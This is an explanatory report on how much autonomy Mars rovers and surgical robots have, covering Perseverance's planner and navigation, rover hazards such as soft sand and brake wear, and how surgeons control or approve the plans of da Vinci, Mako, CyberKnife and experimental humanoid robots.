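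Requiring runs to agree protects well against faulty memory, because random errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer twice. It protects much less against a bad match, because if two patches of ground look alike from above, the same program working on the same pictures could choose the wrong one every time. Runs can also agree to within 10 cm without the position being correct to 10 cm, since a single pixel of the map covers 50 cm. Two successful tests are too few to show how often the rover would get its position wrong.

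NASA says that Perseverance can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, but Maimone and colleagues expect drives of about a kilometre or more in a single plan. At the effective speed of avoid-all driving, one kilometre takes nearly 11 hours, so the rover would have to spread it over several sols. As of October 2026, its record for one sol was still 412 m, set in June 2025. Global localization removes one reason to stop and wait for people, but the rover still needs daylight and energy.

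### How the On Board Planner rearranges the day

AutoNav plans the rover's path, global localization works out its position, and the On Board Planner has controlled its schedule since 5 October 2023.

Before then, people had to predict how long each activity would last and how cold the rover's parts would be at the start. Motors and instruments have to be warm before use, and heating takes longer early in the day. A wrong guess could leave the rover short of energy, so people overestimated. If a drive finished 40 minutes early, the next activity still began at its scheduled time. NASA JPL engineers concluded that these overestimates left the rover idle for part of the day and wasted resources.

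The On Board Planner has the actual temperatures, battery charge and finishing times. It can start an activity earlier when the previous one ends ahead of schedule, cut heating short on a warm day, and schedule the rover's sleep to save energy.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes how the rover's planner builds a schedule. The planner takes one activity and starts with the times when people have allowed that activity to run. It removes the times when the activity would drain the battery too far, draw too much power or break another limit. It then puts the activity in a suitable slot and moves on to the next.

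The planner doesn't move an activity once it has placed it, so it can leave out another activity that would have fit. Suppose the rover has to take a set of pictures between 10:00 and 12:00 and make a radar measurement that must start at 10:00. Each takes an hour, and the two can't overlap. If the planner schedules the pictures first, at 10:00, it has no room for the radar measurement. A program that could backtrack would move the pictures to 11:00 and fit in both.

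Gaines acknowledges that the simpler method, which doesn't backtrack, finds fewer complete schedules. The team accepted this because the rover has little computing power. Its main processor runs at 133 MHz and shares its time among about 90 tasks, some of them critical to the rover's survival. Without backtracking, a scheduling run took an average of six seconds in the first year of use. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) also describes how the team proved that the scheduler always finishes, which is easier to prove for a program that doesn't revisit its choices. People on the ground can make incomplete schedules less likely by taking into account the order in which the scheduler will place the activities.

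According to Chien, these events make the planner draw up a new schedule:

- a new plan takes effect;
- the rover wakes up;
- an activity fails, stops early because of a fault, or misses its chance to start;
- an activity ends earlier or later than expected by more than a set amount;
- a timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

Smaller changes don't need a new schedule. A separate program checks the plan about once a second and can start the next activity early if the rover is idle or delay it if conditions aren't ready. It cancels an activity that has waited too long. Small changes are handled this way partly because scheduling takes priority over AutoNav, the navigation software, on their shared processor, so constantly rebuilding the schedule would keep interrupting the drive. By 25 September 2025, the planner had built 10,688 schedules over 656 sols,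 or about 16 a sol.

The team also restricted what the planner can do. It can't change the communication windows, the periods reserved for radio contact. A rover that slept through one would be out of reach when people might need to correct something. The planner can use the wheels, arm and instruments only by starting command sequences that people have written. Its requests to sleep or wake go through the same checks as requests from Earth, and the fault protection that guards against human mistakes also guards against the planner's.

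People also set how low the battery may fall, how much charge must remain at the end of the plan and how much data the rover may collect. They can mark some activities as optional, and the rover carries those out only if it has time and energy to spare within these limits. The planner can therefore decide whether an optional activity happens, but it can't add one that nobody approved.

Other software makes some choices about what to measure. Chien lists AEGIS, which selects rock targets from images, and adaptive sampling, which lets PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the arm, spend longer on a promising spot. Both choose details of an observation that scientists have requested.

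The planner's record so far is good. Gaines counts five anomalies in the planner's first year that involved flaws in its software, and the rover lost an activity in two of them. In one, the planner failed to schedule the activity, though the software wasn't the only cause. In the other, an unusual way of starting a plan exposed a flaw, and the rover rejected the plan file. Both times, the team used the planner again in the next cycle. By September 2025, the team had gone back to fixed schedules only for conjunction, when the Sun disrupts communication between the planets.

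The planner's benefits are harder to measure. Gaines credits it with nearly 800 m of extra driving in the first year, and up to 75 m on a single drive. It also improved measurements by the SHERLOC instrument on the rover's arm. Under the old system, cautious heating often left SHERLOC warmer than ideal. The planner can start the heating later, or begin the observation as soon as the instrument is ready.

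Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, in which the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, adding about 7.7% to the regular ones. He considers it more valuable that the rover ends its work with more charge in the battery, because the team can then avoid some of the sols otherwise spent recharging and finish a long investigation sooner.

The largest overall estimate comes from Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026), which reported in October 2026 that the software had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. That is plausible given the 7.7% from optional activities and the recharging sols saved. It is harder to tell how much of any such rise the planner caused, because over the same period the rover moved into different terrain and the team on Earth became faster at planning.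 Scientists also chose different targets, and one rock can take many more sols to study than another.

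## Why watch a rover that can avoid obstacles?

AutoNav's map records the height of the ground around Perseverance, which is enough to steer the rover past a boulder or away from a steep slope. The map can't show whether sand will support a wheel, how far a rock extends underground or how worn the brakes are. Soft sand permanently trapped NASA's Spirit rover and held its twin, Opportunity, for more than five weeks.

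People often miss these hazards too. The teams on Earth judged the ground to be easy before Opportunity got stuck and before one of Perseverance's most slippery climbs. They helped more by limiting the risks the rover could take and by working out what to do once it was in trouble.

### Ground that looks safe but doesn't hold

On 26 April 2005, Opportunity was driving blind across a plain of sand ripples, meaning that it followed its commands without looking for obstacles or measuring its real progress. Steve Squyres, the mission's lead scientist, explains in *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* that this seemed appropriate because the rover had safely crossed so many other dunes. But this dune, later named Purgatory, was softer. The wheels turned far enough to cover 50 m on open ground, but the churned-up tracks were only 2 m long. According to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005), the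 wheels dug in more than 10 cm.

The escape took 39 sols, as Maimone, Cheng and Matthies describe in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*. Engineers commanded 2 m of driving at a time and had the rover check its movement with visual odometry. The bare sand had too few features to follow, so the rover used its own wheel tracks. It never moved more than 7 cm in a sol during the first eight sols of attempts. On sol 484 it finally moved so far that the software lost the features it was following, and this stopped the remaining commands, as the engineers had arranged.

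Afterwards, the team limited blind drives over sand to 5 m at a time. After each 5 m, the rover checked for slip by driving a 20 cm step and measuring its progress with visual odometry. If it had moved too little, it stopped for the day. Within months, on sol 603, Opportunity measured 44.5% slip after the first 5 m of a planned 45 m drive, according to *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005). This exceeded the 40% limit, so the rover stopped, and two sols later it drove back to solid rock.

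A slip check can only detect soft ground after the rover has driven onto it. In April 2009, Spirit was driving beside a low plateau when its left wheels broke through a crust into soft sand. Rayl (2010) reports that this happened without warning, at the edge of a shallow, sand-filled crater. The wheels dug in more than hub deep, according to *Mars Rover Yielding New Clues While Lodged in Martian Soil* (2009).

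Spirit already had one dead wheel, and another failed in November while it was trying to get out. Engineers rehearsed escape manoeuvres with a test rover in a sandbox at JPL. The last drives were the most successful yet, but winter was coming and the solar panels would soon produce too little energy for driving. According to JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Spirit Starts a New Chapter*, the team decided to use the remaining drives to tilt the panels towards the Sun, because at its current angle the rover probably couldn't keep communicating through the winter. Spirit last made contact on 22 March 2010, according to JPL's *NASA's Spirit Rover Completes Mission on Mars*. It had lasted six years on a mission planned for 90 days, so age and the failed wheels also played a part in its loss. But a rover that could still drive would have had a better chance of finding a sunny slope.

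Better obstacle avoidance probably wouldn't have saved Spirit or Opportunity. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies write that the rovers had no onboard way to detect hazards such as slippery sand, which don't show in the shape of the ground. Drivers on Earth had to mark suspicious areas by hand.

Perseverance has more information, but its predictions are still crude. AutoNav uses a slip table, which lists how much slip to expect at each tilt, to calculate where the wheels could end up after roughly the next metre. It then checks whether all those positions are safe. A single table gives the same prediction for an 18-degree slope whether the ground is bedrock or loose dust. According to Verma and colleagues, in 2024 the team prepared alternative tables for different kinds of ground. The choice of table depends on slip measured after the rover has entered an area, so the rover has to drive some distance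 there before it can use the better prediction.

These tables were first used on Summerland Trail, Perseverance's route up the rim of Jezero Crater in September and October 2024. (Maimone and colleagues print the year as 2025, but NASA dates sol 1295, in the middle of the climb, to 11 October 2024.) The team had expected a simple drive, because the slope was moderate and the surface resembled ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed without trouble. The ground turned out to be loosely packed dust and sand under a thin, brittle crust. On several days the rover drove only about half as far as it would have on firmer ground, and once it completed just 20% of the planned route.

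Perseverance's drives kept faulting even after planners raised the slip limits. On 3 October, planners had the rover try driving backwards, driving across the slope and moving closer to the trail's northern edge. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Looks Back While Climbing Slippery Slope* (2024) reports that all three improved the grip, but moving closer to the northern edge helped most, probably because larger rocks lay close to the surface there. The rover eventually reached the top. AutoNav could search for a path up the slope, but it could not test different driving methods and then change the strategy for the whole climb.

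Images from orbit can reveal some sand traps, and Universe Today lists sand traps among the hazards that Claude identified for the December 2025 drives. Such images would have helped less at Purgatory, which looked like the ripples around it, or with Spirit, whose trap lay under a crust.

### When the rover can't measure its own movement

Near the top of the crater rim, slip fell back to manageable levels, but the ground was so featureless that Perseverance's visual odometry often had nothing to track. The rover crossed 75 m of this ground in three drives, on sols 1339, 1342 and 1347 (25 November to 3 December 2024).

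Maimone and colleagues report that visual odometry had succeeded 99.83% of the time by December 2025, but that this short stretch accounted for 34 failures, or 42% of the mission's total. They don't give a failure rate for the stretch itself, but their figures allow an estimate:

total failures = 34 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 81

total attempts = 81 ÷ 0.0017 ≈ 47,600

The rover had driven about 42.3 km by then. If its visual odometry attempts were evenly spaced, it made one about every 0.9 m, or roughly 85 over the 75 m stretch. Thirty-four of those failed, a rate of about 40%. The rate on the rest of the route was about 0.1%, so visual odometry was about 400 times as likely to fail on this stretch.

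The even spacing is an assumption, and planners may have changed how often the rover took measurements. But one of the three drives gives a similar figure. On sol 1342 there were 21 failures over 50 m, or 37% by the same method.

The failures came in a cluster, so the mission-wide average would be a poor guide to the risk of a single drive. If they had been spread evenly along the route, a typical 75 m stretch would have had a 13% chance of containing any. A cluster is also far more dangerous than the same number of isolated failures. After a single failure, the rover can rely on its wheel turns for a metre or so until the next measurement. During a long run of failures, it can't detect whether it is moving, as happened to Opportunity at Purgatory. Fault protection therefore stops a drive when visual odometry fails too often, and it stopped the first two of these drives.

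For the drive on sol 1347, the rover planners replaced the standard rule with a looser one that required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 m. They thought this was safe because, according to the mechanical design specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 m without moving forward. The ground had also been firm over the previous sols, so the rover was unlikely to dig itself in. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 m, then recovered when the rover reached ground with more visible detail.

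The new rule still limited the damage from a wrong guess. At Purgatory, Opportunity's wheels had turned for 50 m, while the planners now allowed only 20 m. But the rule depended on the design figure and on the assumption that the next 20 m would be as firm as the ground already crossed. On a slope like Summerland Trail, the same change would have been reckless. The planners could relax the rule because they knew why visual odometry was failing and had separate evidence about the ground.

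Perseverance could also stop while people worked this out. The Ingenuity helicopter, which travelled to Mars with Perseverance, could not do this in flight. Its navigation system used a downward-facing camera to track features on the ground, and its designers had expected flat, pebbly terrain. By its 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, it was among steep sand ripples with few features.

The flight was meant to be a short vertical hop. Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds it was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Contact resumed the next day, and pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

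JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the most likely explanation for the Ingenuity helicopter's crash. Without a good estimate of its speed, the helicopter touched down while moving sideways too fast. It hit the slope of a ripple and tipped, and the sudden movement overloaded the spinning blades and snapped all four. Investigators had no eyewitnesses and couldn't rule out other explanations. SpaceNews quotes Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first chief pilot, as saying that steep local slopes may have contributed.

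Human supervision didn't prevent this accident. People had planned the flight, but the signal delay kept them from helping during the half minute or so that it lasted. Ingenuity had already completed 71 flights, though its designers had planned for no more than five, so accepting some risk with it was reasonable. Perseverance's operators faced a similar loss of visual information ten months later, but their vehicle could wait several days for a decision.

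### Deciding what a rock is worth

In soft sand the team would always prefer less risk, but when drilling it often has to choose between a safer rock and a more interesting one. The operators distinguish hardware risks, which could damage the rover, from fault risks, which could stop the work and cause delays but should leave the rover unharmed.

Both of the awkward drilling decisions in 2025 depended on this distinction. At Great Mountain (sol 1456), the team accepted the risk of a slip. The arm lost 104 of the roughly 350 newtons with which it normally presses on a rock, and the attempt failed. At Drakes Point (sol 1565), the operators went ahead only after ruling out a hardware risk, and they got a usable patch even though the rock moved.

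Two results can't show whether the team's policy was right, because luck affects each outcome. But in both cases, the decision required more than an estimate of whether the rock would move. Someone also had to judge how valuable the science was and whether it justified risking the loss of one or more sols to a complicated recovery. Better software could improve the estimate, but it wouldn't settle what the scientists should be willing to give up.

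The team had already built the same distinction into its calculations. Before drilling, operators have to allow for the arm landing slightly off target. They used to allow for 99.7% of possible positions, which meant checking the terrain up to 29 mm to the side unless they had close-up pictures. Taking those pictures first used a whole planning cycle.

In 2024 the operators reduced the allowance to about 17 mm, enough to cover 87% of positions, for checks where a mistake would only spoil the result or cause a fault. They kept the 99.7% standard for anything that could damage the rover. This change, together with software that cut the target checks from hours to seconds, reduced a grinding operation from three planning cycles to two.

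The first six operations under the new method caused no unnecessary faults, and the rover placed its instruments on all six patches. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if every position outside the 87% had caused a problem, there would still have been about a 43% chance of six clean results.

Some scientific choices are also hard to undo. By spring 2025 the rover had eight sample tubes left, and the scientists worried about finding an exceptional rock after filling the last one. At their request, engineers developed a way to empty an unsealed tube. The scientists can now leave a good sample unsealed and replace it if they find something better, but they still have to decide when to stop looking.

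### Wear that nobody can repair

No one on Mars can tow a rover out of the sand or replace a worn part. Missions therefore have to limit how much they use a rover's hardware, and those limits may be unrelated to the terrain ahead.

For example, a problem with Perseverance's steering brakes halted driving in February 2024. To save electronics, the rover's designers had one control channel open and close two brakes together. When a rock jammed one steering motor, its brake couldn't close until the paired motor had also stopped. Meanwhile, the jammed motor could spring backwards as the tension was released, so its brake sometimes closed while the motor was still turning too fast. This is called a hard brake, and it can damage both the brake and the motor.

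The worst-affected motor had used three of its five permitted hard brakes after the rover had done only 28% of its expected driving. At that rate, the motor would have reached its limit before the rover was halfway through that driving. Curiosity had recorded only three hard brakes across all its driving and steering motors in 2,531 sols.

AutoNav's height map would not have shown this problem. Engineers found it in the motor data and changed nine settings. Later motor faults ended without hard brakes, so the fix worked. But after the climb up Summerland Trail, the steering motors faulted several times on easy ground. Engineers traced these faults to the new settings and had to revise them.

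The brakes were also wearing at start-up. The motors can shift slightly overnight, and in the morning they could turn and scrape the brakes' teeth before the brakes had fully opened. In September 2025 the team introduced a start-up routine that holds the motors still while the brakes open.

The drill has a limited life too. In November 2022, the hammer mechanism in a test drill on Earth failed, although an earlier test unit had lasted three times the expected mission. In response, engineers added up the minutes the Mars drill had spent hammering at each speed and projected its future use. The projected total was lower than planned, but the drill was on course to exceed the plan at some middle speeds because it had met more medium-to-hard rocks than expected.

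The rover has to last much longer than its designers intended. They planned for 20 km of driving and tested the motors to 40 km. NASA has since asked the team to keep it working for more than a decade longer, to support a future effort to bring its samples to Earth. Engineers retested the motors to 150 km and approved the rover for 100 km. They had no spare motors for some of these tests, so they took several from Perseverance's full-size twin at JPL, which then couldn't drive.

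Much of the mission's scientific value is now inside the rover. Perseverance had sealed 31 tubes by December 2025 and had left 10 at a depot on the surface, which puts 21 on board. If it became stuck somewhere a later mission couldn't reach, those samples might be lost. The team's caution about a steering brake makes more sense given that risk.

### How far a safe stop helps

Most faults only delay the rover, though, because it stops and waits. Slip checks let Opportunity resume driving after a sol or two, instead of the 39 sols it needed to leave Purgatory. Perseverance faulted repeatedly on Summerland Trail without getting permanently stuck.

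The On Board Planner has further reduced the time and energy lost when the rover stops. On sols 942 and 947, attempts to collect a sample ended in faults, and each time the planner cancelled the heating and computer time that the remaining work would have needed. That saved nearly 40% of a full battery charge per plan. The team finished the sample on the third attempt and fitted a drive of more than 300 m into the same weekend. Verma and colleagues estimate that, without the planner, reaching that point would have taken three more weekday planning cycles.

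For most faults, it is enough that the rover can stop itself, which is a good reason to let AutoNav drive without a person checking every metre. But a stop can come too late. In 2006, more than a year after getting stuck at Purgatory, Opportunity detected that it was making no progress and stopped itself. Its rear wheels had already dug in partway up their hubs, and the team still had to plan its escape, according to The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*. On Perseverance, the automatic response to a jammed wheel damaged the brakes.

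A rover can also stop unnecessarily. In August 2022, fault protection halted Perseverance's arm because a sensor measured an excess force of 93 newtons, as if the arm had hit something. Pictures showed it touching nothing. Engineers found that the sensor had drifted since its calibration on Earth and was colder than its calibrated range. A temperature difference within the arm was also adding a real load. The stop did no harm, but the rover couldn't have worked out that the reading was misleading, and a looser limit might have missed a real collision. The team eventually recalibrated the sensor using measurements taken on Mars.

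A rough calculation shows why people accept these delays. Ten more years of work is about 3,550 sols. If every sol is equally valuable, an extra sol of checking is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of losing the rover by more than about 1 in 3,550. Few people could estimate such a small probability reliably, and counting the samples on board would justify even more caution. The same reasoning explains why the team could gamble on Drakes Point. Once the operators had ruled out damage to the rover, they were risking only a few sols.

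## Who controls a surgical robot during an operation?

In most robotic operations, a surgeon controls every movement the robot makes. With the da Vinci, the surgeon decides where, when and how deeply to cut, and the robot reproduces the surgeon's movements. A rover in trouble can stop and wait days for instructions, but a surgical robot needs people nearby who can act within minutes because the patient is under anaesthetic.

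A few other machines cut or irradiate tissue by themselves. A doctor makes the main decisions beforehand by approving a plan, then watches the machine carry it out and can stop it.

### A da Vinci operation

Surgeons begin a robotic gallbladder removal by hand. They make several small cuts in the abdomen, put a hollow tube called a port through each one, and inflate the abdomen with gas to make room. The team then moves the robot's cart to the table and attaches its arms to the ports, a step called docking.

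Each instrument works like a lever that passes through the abdominal wall, and its shaft drags on the wall if it pivots anywhere other than the port. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional surgical robots hold the pivot point in place mechanically once the team has lined it up with the port. A clumsy hand movement at the console therefore can't shift it.

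The surgeon sits at the console, looks into a display that shows each eye a separate image, and moves two hand controls. According to Intuitive's *Problem Solver*, the surgeon controls both the instruments and the camera, and the picture reaches the display in less than 16 milliseconds. That is about the time between frames in video at 60 frames per second, and it doesn't include the time an instrument takes to follow the surgeon's hand.

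The robot changes the surgeon's movements in two ways. The first is scaling:

instrument movement = hand movement ÷ scaling factor

With a scaling factor of three, a 15 mm hand movement moves the instrument 5 mm. The robot also filters out tremor. A hand typically trembles about 8 to 12 times a second, and most deliberate movements are slower, so software can remove the fast part of the signal and pass on the rest. Scaling shrinks any tremor that gets through.

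Neither function checks whether a movement is appropriate. If the surgeon mistakes one duct for another and closes the scissors, the robot will cut the wrong duct.

An assistant beside the patient changes instruments, holds tissue aside, uses suction and cleans the camera. On 31 July 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a feature called Tool Eject, which lets the surgeon retract an instrument or the camera from a menu at the console, though the assistant still removes it from the patient. Tool Eject appears to be a small exception to the rule that the robot only copies the surgeon's hands, but the surgeon still starts the movement, and it takes the instrument away from the tissue.

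If the surgeon's head leaves the display, the robot's arms lock in place. According to the documentation for the dVRK, a research version of the da Vinci, the system won't enable teleoperation unless a head sensor detects an operator. Laboratories without the sensor have used a foot pedal as a "dead man switch", which allows the arms to move only while someone presses it.

The head sensor protects the patient if a surgeon turns to speak to a colleague and knocks the controls. It can't detect that a surgeon who is looking at the display has misread the anatomy.

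Locking the arms is also less useful than stopping a rover, because a motionless instrument does nothing to stop an artery from bleeding. The team may have to convert to conventional surgery, which means removing the robot's instruments, moving its arms away and finishing with hand-held instruments or through a larger cut. Surgeons may convert because of bleeding, scar tissue, a poor view or a fault in the robot. The surgeon at the console normally has to put on sterile clothing before touching the patient, so the assistant must handle the start of an emergency alone.

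### What da Vinci 5 adds

Surgeons using earlier da Vinci models judged force largely by watching how tissue stretched. Da Vinci 5, which the FDA first cleared in March 2024, can also let them feel it. According to the FDA documents in Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* (2026), sensors measure the force at an instrument's tip, and the console reproduces it in the hand controls. In July 2025, the FDA cleared an on-screen gauge that shows the same forces (FDA, 2025).

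Force feedback gives the surgeon more information but doesn't let the robot make decisions, and the extra information doesn't always help. The FDA's indications include a warning against using the force feedback needle driver in hysterectomy (removal of the womb) and myomectomy (removal of fibroids), because of a risk of vaginal bleeding. Surgeons can still use da Vinci 5 for these operations, but according to the FDA documents, they should suture with a needle driver without force feedback.

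The warning came from a trial of 53 patients, which Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000, da Vinci Insufflator and Tube Set* (2024) summarises. Eight patients had nine adverse events between them. Two patients in the gynaecology group returned to hospital, and one needed another operation. A comparison with earlier robotic cases suggested that the needle driver increased bleeding in some procedures. The summary gives no cause, but surgeons who could feel the tension in the thread may have pulled their stitches less tight. The trial was too small to measure the risk precisely, but the warning was a sensible precaution.

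The FDA cleared several changes to da Vinci 5 in 2026:

- **January:** nine types of heart procedure, including mitral valve repair and replacement, according to Intuitive's *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures* (2026). Surgeons may use only instruments without force feedback for these.
- **March:** redesigned force feedback instruments, with a new cleaning method and a higher limit on how many times hospitals can use them.
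- **July:** Tool Eject.

MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that Intuitive plans to add force feedback for heart surgery later. The January clearance covered more types of operations but did not change who performs them. According to both the March and July documents, the system's principles of operation are unchanged, and the July indications still require its users to be trained physicians.

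### Machines that follow an approved plan

Some bone-cutting robots leave the tool in the surgeon's hand but limit where it can go. Before a joint replacement with Stryker's Mako, the surgeon approves a scan-based plan that shows where the implant will sit and how much bone to remove. In a step called registration, the surgeon then touches points on the exposed bone with a tracked probe so that the software can match the scan to the patient.

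During the cut, a virtual boundary keeps the tool inside the planned region, but the surgeon has to make every cut within it.

A virtual boundary has the same weakness as a rover's keep-out zone, because both depend on knowing where the machine is. If a tracker attached to the bone slips by 3 mm after registration, the boundary can be 3 mm out of place. The robot would then stop the surgeon from cutting some of the bone they planned to remove and allow a cut into bone they planned to keep. The surgeon has to notice that the tool is stopping in the wrong place.

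Think Surgical's TSolution One does the cutting itself. The software produces a plan for the patient's anatomy, the surgeon approves the plan and registers the bone, and the robot mills the cavity for the implant. Bone suits this method because it is rigid and the team can hold it still.

The prostate is soft and can move, which makes a plan made before the procedure less reliable. With Procept BioRobotics' AquaBeam, the surgeon makes the treatment map during the procedure, using ultrasound and a camera inside the urethra. The robot then removes the mapped tissue with a waterjet, without heat, while the surgeon follows its progress on ultrasound. An error in the map could direct the jet at tissue the surgeon wanted to keep, so the surgeon's most important check comes before the jet starts.

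Radiotherapy machines may have to follow a target that never stops moving. A tumour in the lung can shift by a centimetre or more with each breath. Accuray's CyberKnife carries its radiation source on a robotic arm and tracks breathing in three steps:

1. Cameras continuously follow markers on the patient's chest.
2. X-ray images, taken at intervals, show where the tumour is at different points in the breath.
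3. Software uses the relationship between the two to estimate the tumour's position between X-rays, and the arm moves the beam to match.

The doctor chooses the target and the dose before treatment. The machine then redirects the beam as the patient breathes, without a person approving each correction, because no person could redirect it accurately with every breath. Staff watch from outside the room because the radiation would harm them. New X-ray images show whether the machine's estimate of the tumour's position is still correct. A cough or a change in breathing can make the estimate wrong, and the treatment then has to pause.

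| System | What a person approves | What people watch | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | No automatic cutting plan; the surgeon decides each movement | The camera image | Any movement, by holding still or leaving the display |
| Mako | The implant plan and the boundary | The tool, the bone and the plan on a screen | The saw or burr in their hand |
| TSolution One | The milling plan and the registration | The cutter and a monitor | The automatic milling |
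| AquaBeam | The map of tissue to remove | The ultrasound and camera images | The waterjet |
| CyberKnife | The target, the dose and the treatment plan | The patient and the tracking images | The radiation beam |

Stopping these machines prevents further harm but can't restore bone or tissue, or undo a dose already delivered. If a cutter moves at 20 mm a second and the surgeon takes half a second to react (both figures are illustrative), the cutter travels 10 mm before the surgeon presses the stop button. The person watching therefore gives little protection against a small or fast error, and safety depends mostly on a correct plan and accurate registration.

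### How many robots do more than copy the surgeon?

Lee and colleagues found that 86% of the surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023 were at Level 1, 8% at Level 2 and 6% at Level 3. The team searched two FDA databases of clearance decisions and a register of medical devices in March 2023 and again in December. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand. The team reviewed 6,445 reports in full and matched 1,620 of them to 49 separate robots.

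Thirty-four of the robots were new in that period. The other 15 were already on the market and gained clearance for added capabilities. Of the three Level 3 robots, the FDA first cleared the hair-harvesting and prostate biopsy robots in 2011 and the TSolution One in 2015. Companies introduced more Level 2 robots after 2017, but the FDA cleared no new robots at Level 3, the highest level in use, in the eight years after 2015.

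The percentages are shares of products, not operations, so a robot that hospitals use every day counts the same as one that few of them own. Since the da Vinci is the most widely used surgical robot, surgeons probably control every movement in more than 86% of robotic operations, but the review isn't enough to confirm that.

None of the three Level 3 robots on Lee and colleagues' list sutures, although *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, which repeats the 6% figure, describes these systems as capable of suturing or handling tissue autonomously.

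*Surgery 4.0*, an article about the future of operating rooms, rates bone milling higher, at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye before the lasers reshape it in a programmed sequence. But Level 4 normally means that a robot makes medical decisions, and these machines only carry out a sequence a surgeon has approved, so Lee and colleagues' lower rating for bone milling seems right. Laser eye surgery still shows that a machine can treat tissue without a surgeon's hand guiding it when the target is accessible and the plan is precise. Lee and colleagues' list of Level 2 and 3 robots omits eye lasers and radiotherapy machines, which are among the most autonomous medical equipment.

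Newer clearances have mostly added competition for the da Vinci. MedTech Dive (2025) reports that Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus both gained FDA clearance in December 2025. SS Innovations applied for clearance of its SSi Mantra the same month, and Johnson & Johnson applied for its Ottava in January 2026. Surgeons control the instruments of all four from a console. Adding Hugo and Versius Plus to Lee and colleagues' count at Level 1 would keep the share at that level at 86% (44 of 51). A proper update would also include every other robot cleared since 2023.

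### Surgery from another city or continent

A surgeon who controls every movement doesn't have to be in the same building as the patient. In September 2001, Jacques Marescaux, in New York, used a robot called ZEUS to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, more than 6,000 km away. Marescaux and colleagues reported in *Nature* that month that the average delay between the surgeon's movement and its appearance on the screen was 155 milliseconds.

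Distance accounts for only part of that. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a direct cable of 6,200 km would give:

round-trip delay = 2 × 6,200 ÷ 200,000 = 0.062 seconds

Over the shortest possible route, signal travel accounts for 62 of the 155 milliseconds of delay. Encoding and decoding the video, and a longer cable route, can account for the rest. Better equipment can cut the processing time, but nothing can remove the 62 milliseconds. An instrument moving at 10 mm a second travels about 1.6 mm during the full delay, before the surgeon sees the movement.

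Surgeons in Strasbourg stood by the patient, ready to take over. A remote operation needs a team in the room even when the connection is excellent, because the distant surgeon can't place the ports, change an instrument or convert to open surgery. If the connection fails, the robot can hold still, but someone in the room has to finish the operation.

In June 2025, Vipul Patel, operating from Florida, removed the prostate of a patient about 11,000 km away in Angola. Over that distance, a direct fibre would add a round-trip delay of at least 110 milliseconds. ABC News reported that Patel had members of his team with the patient in case the connection failed. Remote surgery can therefore bring a specialist's skill to a distant hospital, but the patient still needs a local surgeon who can handle an emergency.

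### The humanoid robots that operated on pigs

In July 2026, *Nature* published a study in which surgeons at the University of California San Diego used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from two living pigs. A senior surgeon controlled the instruments from a console in both operations, and the robots didn't plan or decide anything.

*Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, February 2026) reported an earlier, simpler test in which a teleoperated humanoid held the camera for a surgeon operating on a cadaver. Both teams used the Unitree G1, a relatively cheap robot that anyone can buy and that was not designed for surgery.

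For the pig operations, surgeons placed four ports by hand, as they would for an ordinary robotic gallbladder removal. The team attached printed markers so that the robot's head camera could locate the ports, then put the robot in a safety harness beside the table. A custom mount allowed the robot to hold instruments made for human hands.

Unlike a da Vinci, the G1 has no mechanical pivot at the port. Software has to estimate the port's position and calculate how to move the robot's wrist so that the instrument pivots there. But the animal's breathing moved the ports, and the robot's base drifted slightly. The software smoothed out small changes. If the drift became too large, the team paused and recalibrated the robot.

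According to Liang and colleagues, the second humanoid held the camera and tissue only briefly, during the first operation. A human assistant did most of that work in both operations. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* suggested a larger role for the second robot, announcing that two humanoids had been used to complete the two operations.

People also did one of the most critical steps by hand. Before removing a gallbladder, the surgical team has to close the duct that drains it and the artery that supplies it. The robot had no suitable clip applier, so the team moved one of its arms aside and closed both with conventional instruments.

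The surgeon spent 56 minutes 15 seconds at the controls in the first operation and 31 minutes 59 seconds in the second. These times exclude the longer pauses, so the operations themselves took longer. The times for the separate stages of the second operation add up to 34 minutes 58 seconds, about three minutes more than the stated total. The second operation was faster by either figure, but with only one surgeon and two animals, practice or an easier gallbladder could explain the difference.

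The team had to calibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. There were also two pauses of more than three minutes in the first and three in the second. The team had agreed beforehand to convert to conventional surgery if:

- the animal's circulation became unstable;
- the surgeon couldn't see or reach well enough to continue safely;
- the robot's technical limits prevented safe completion.

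Neither operation met these conditions. In the second, the team used suction and electrocautery to control some spilled bile and slight bleeding from the liver.

The robot relied on the surgeon to move its instruments, which followed their hands after about 156 milliseconds in tests outside the animals. Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies that considered 150 milliseconds the desirable limit. Even with the patient close by, a surgeon using the humanoid faced almost the same delay as in the 2001 transatlantic operation, although the 2001 figure also includes the time the picture took to return.

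The robot followed a straight line more accurately than a circle. Along a line of about 94 mm, the instrument tip strayed by an average of 1.3 mm. Around a circle 80 mm across, it was typically 10.4 mm too far in or out, about a quarter of the circle's radius. Liang and colleagues put the accuracy of established surgical robots at about 1 mm. They attribute much of the gap to having to measure the hand-held instruments on their own, because the manufacturer doesn't publish the dimensions.

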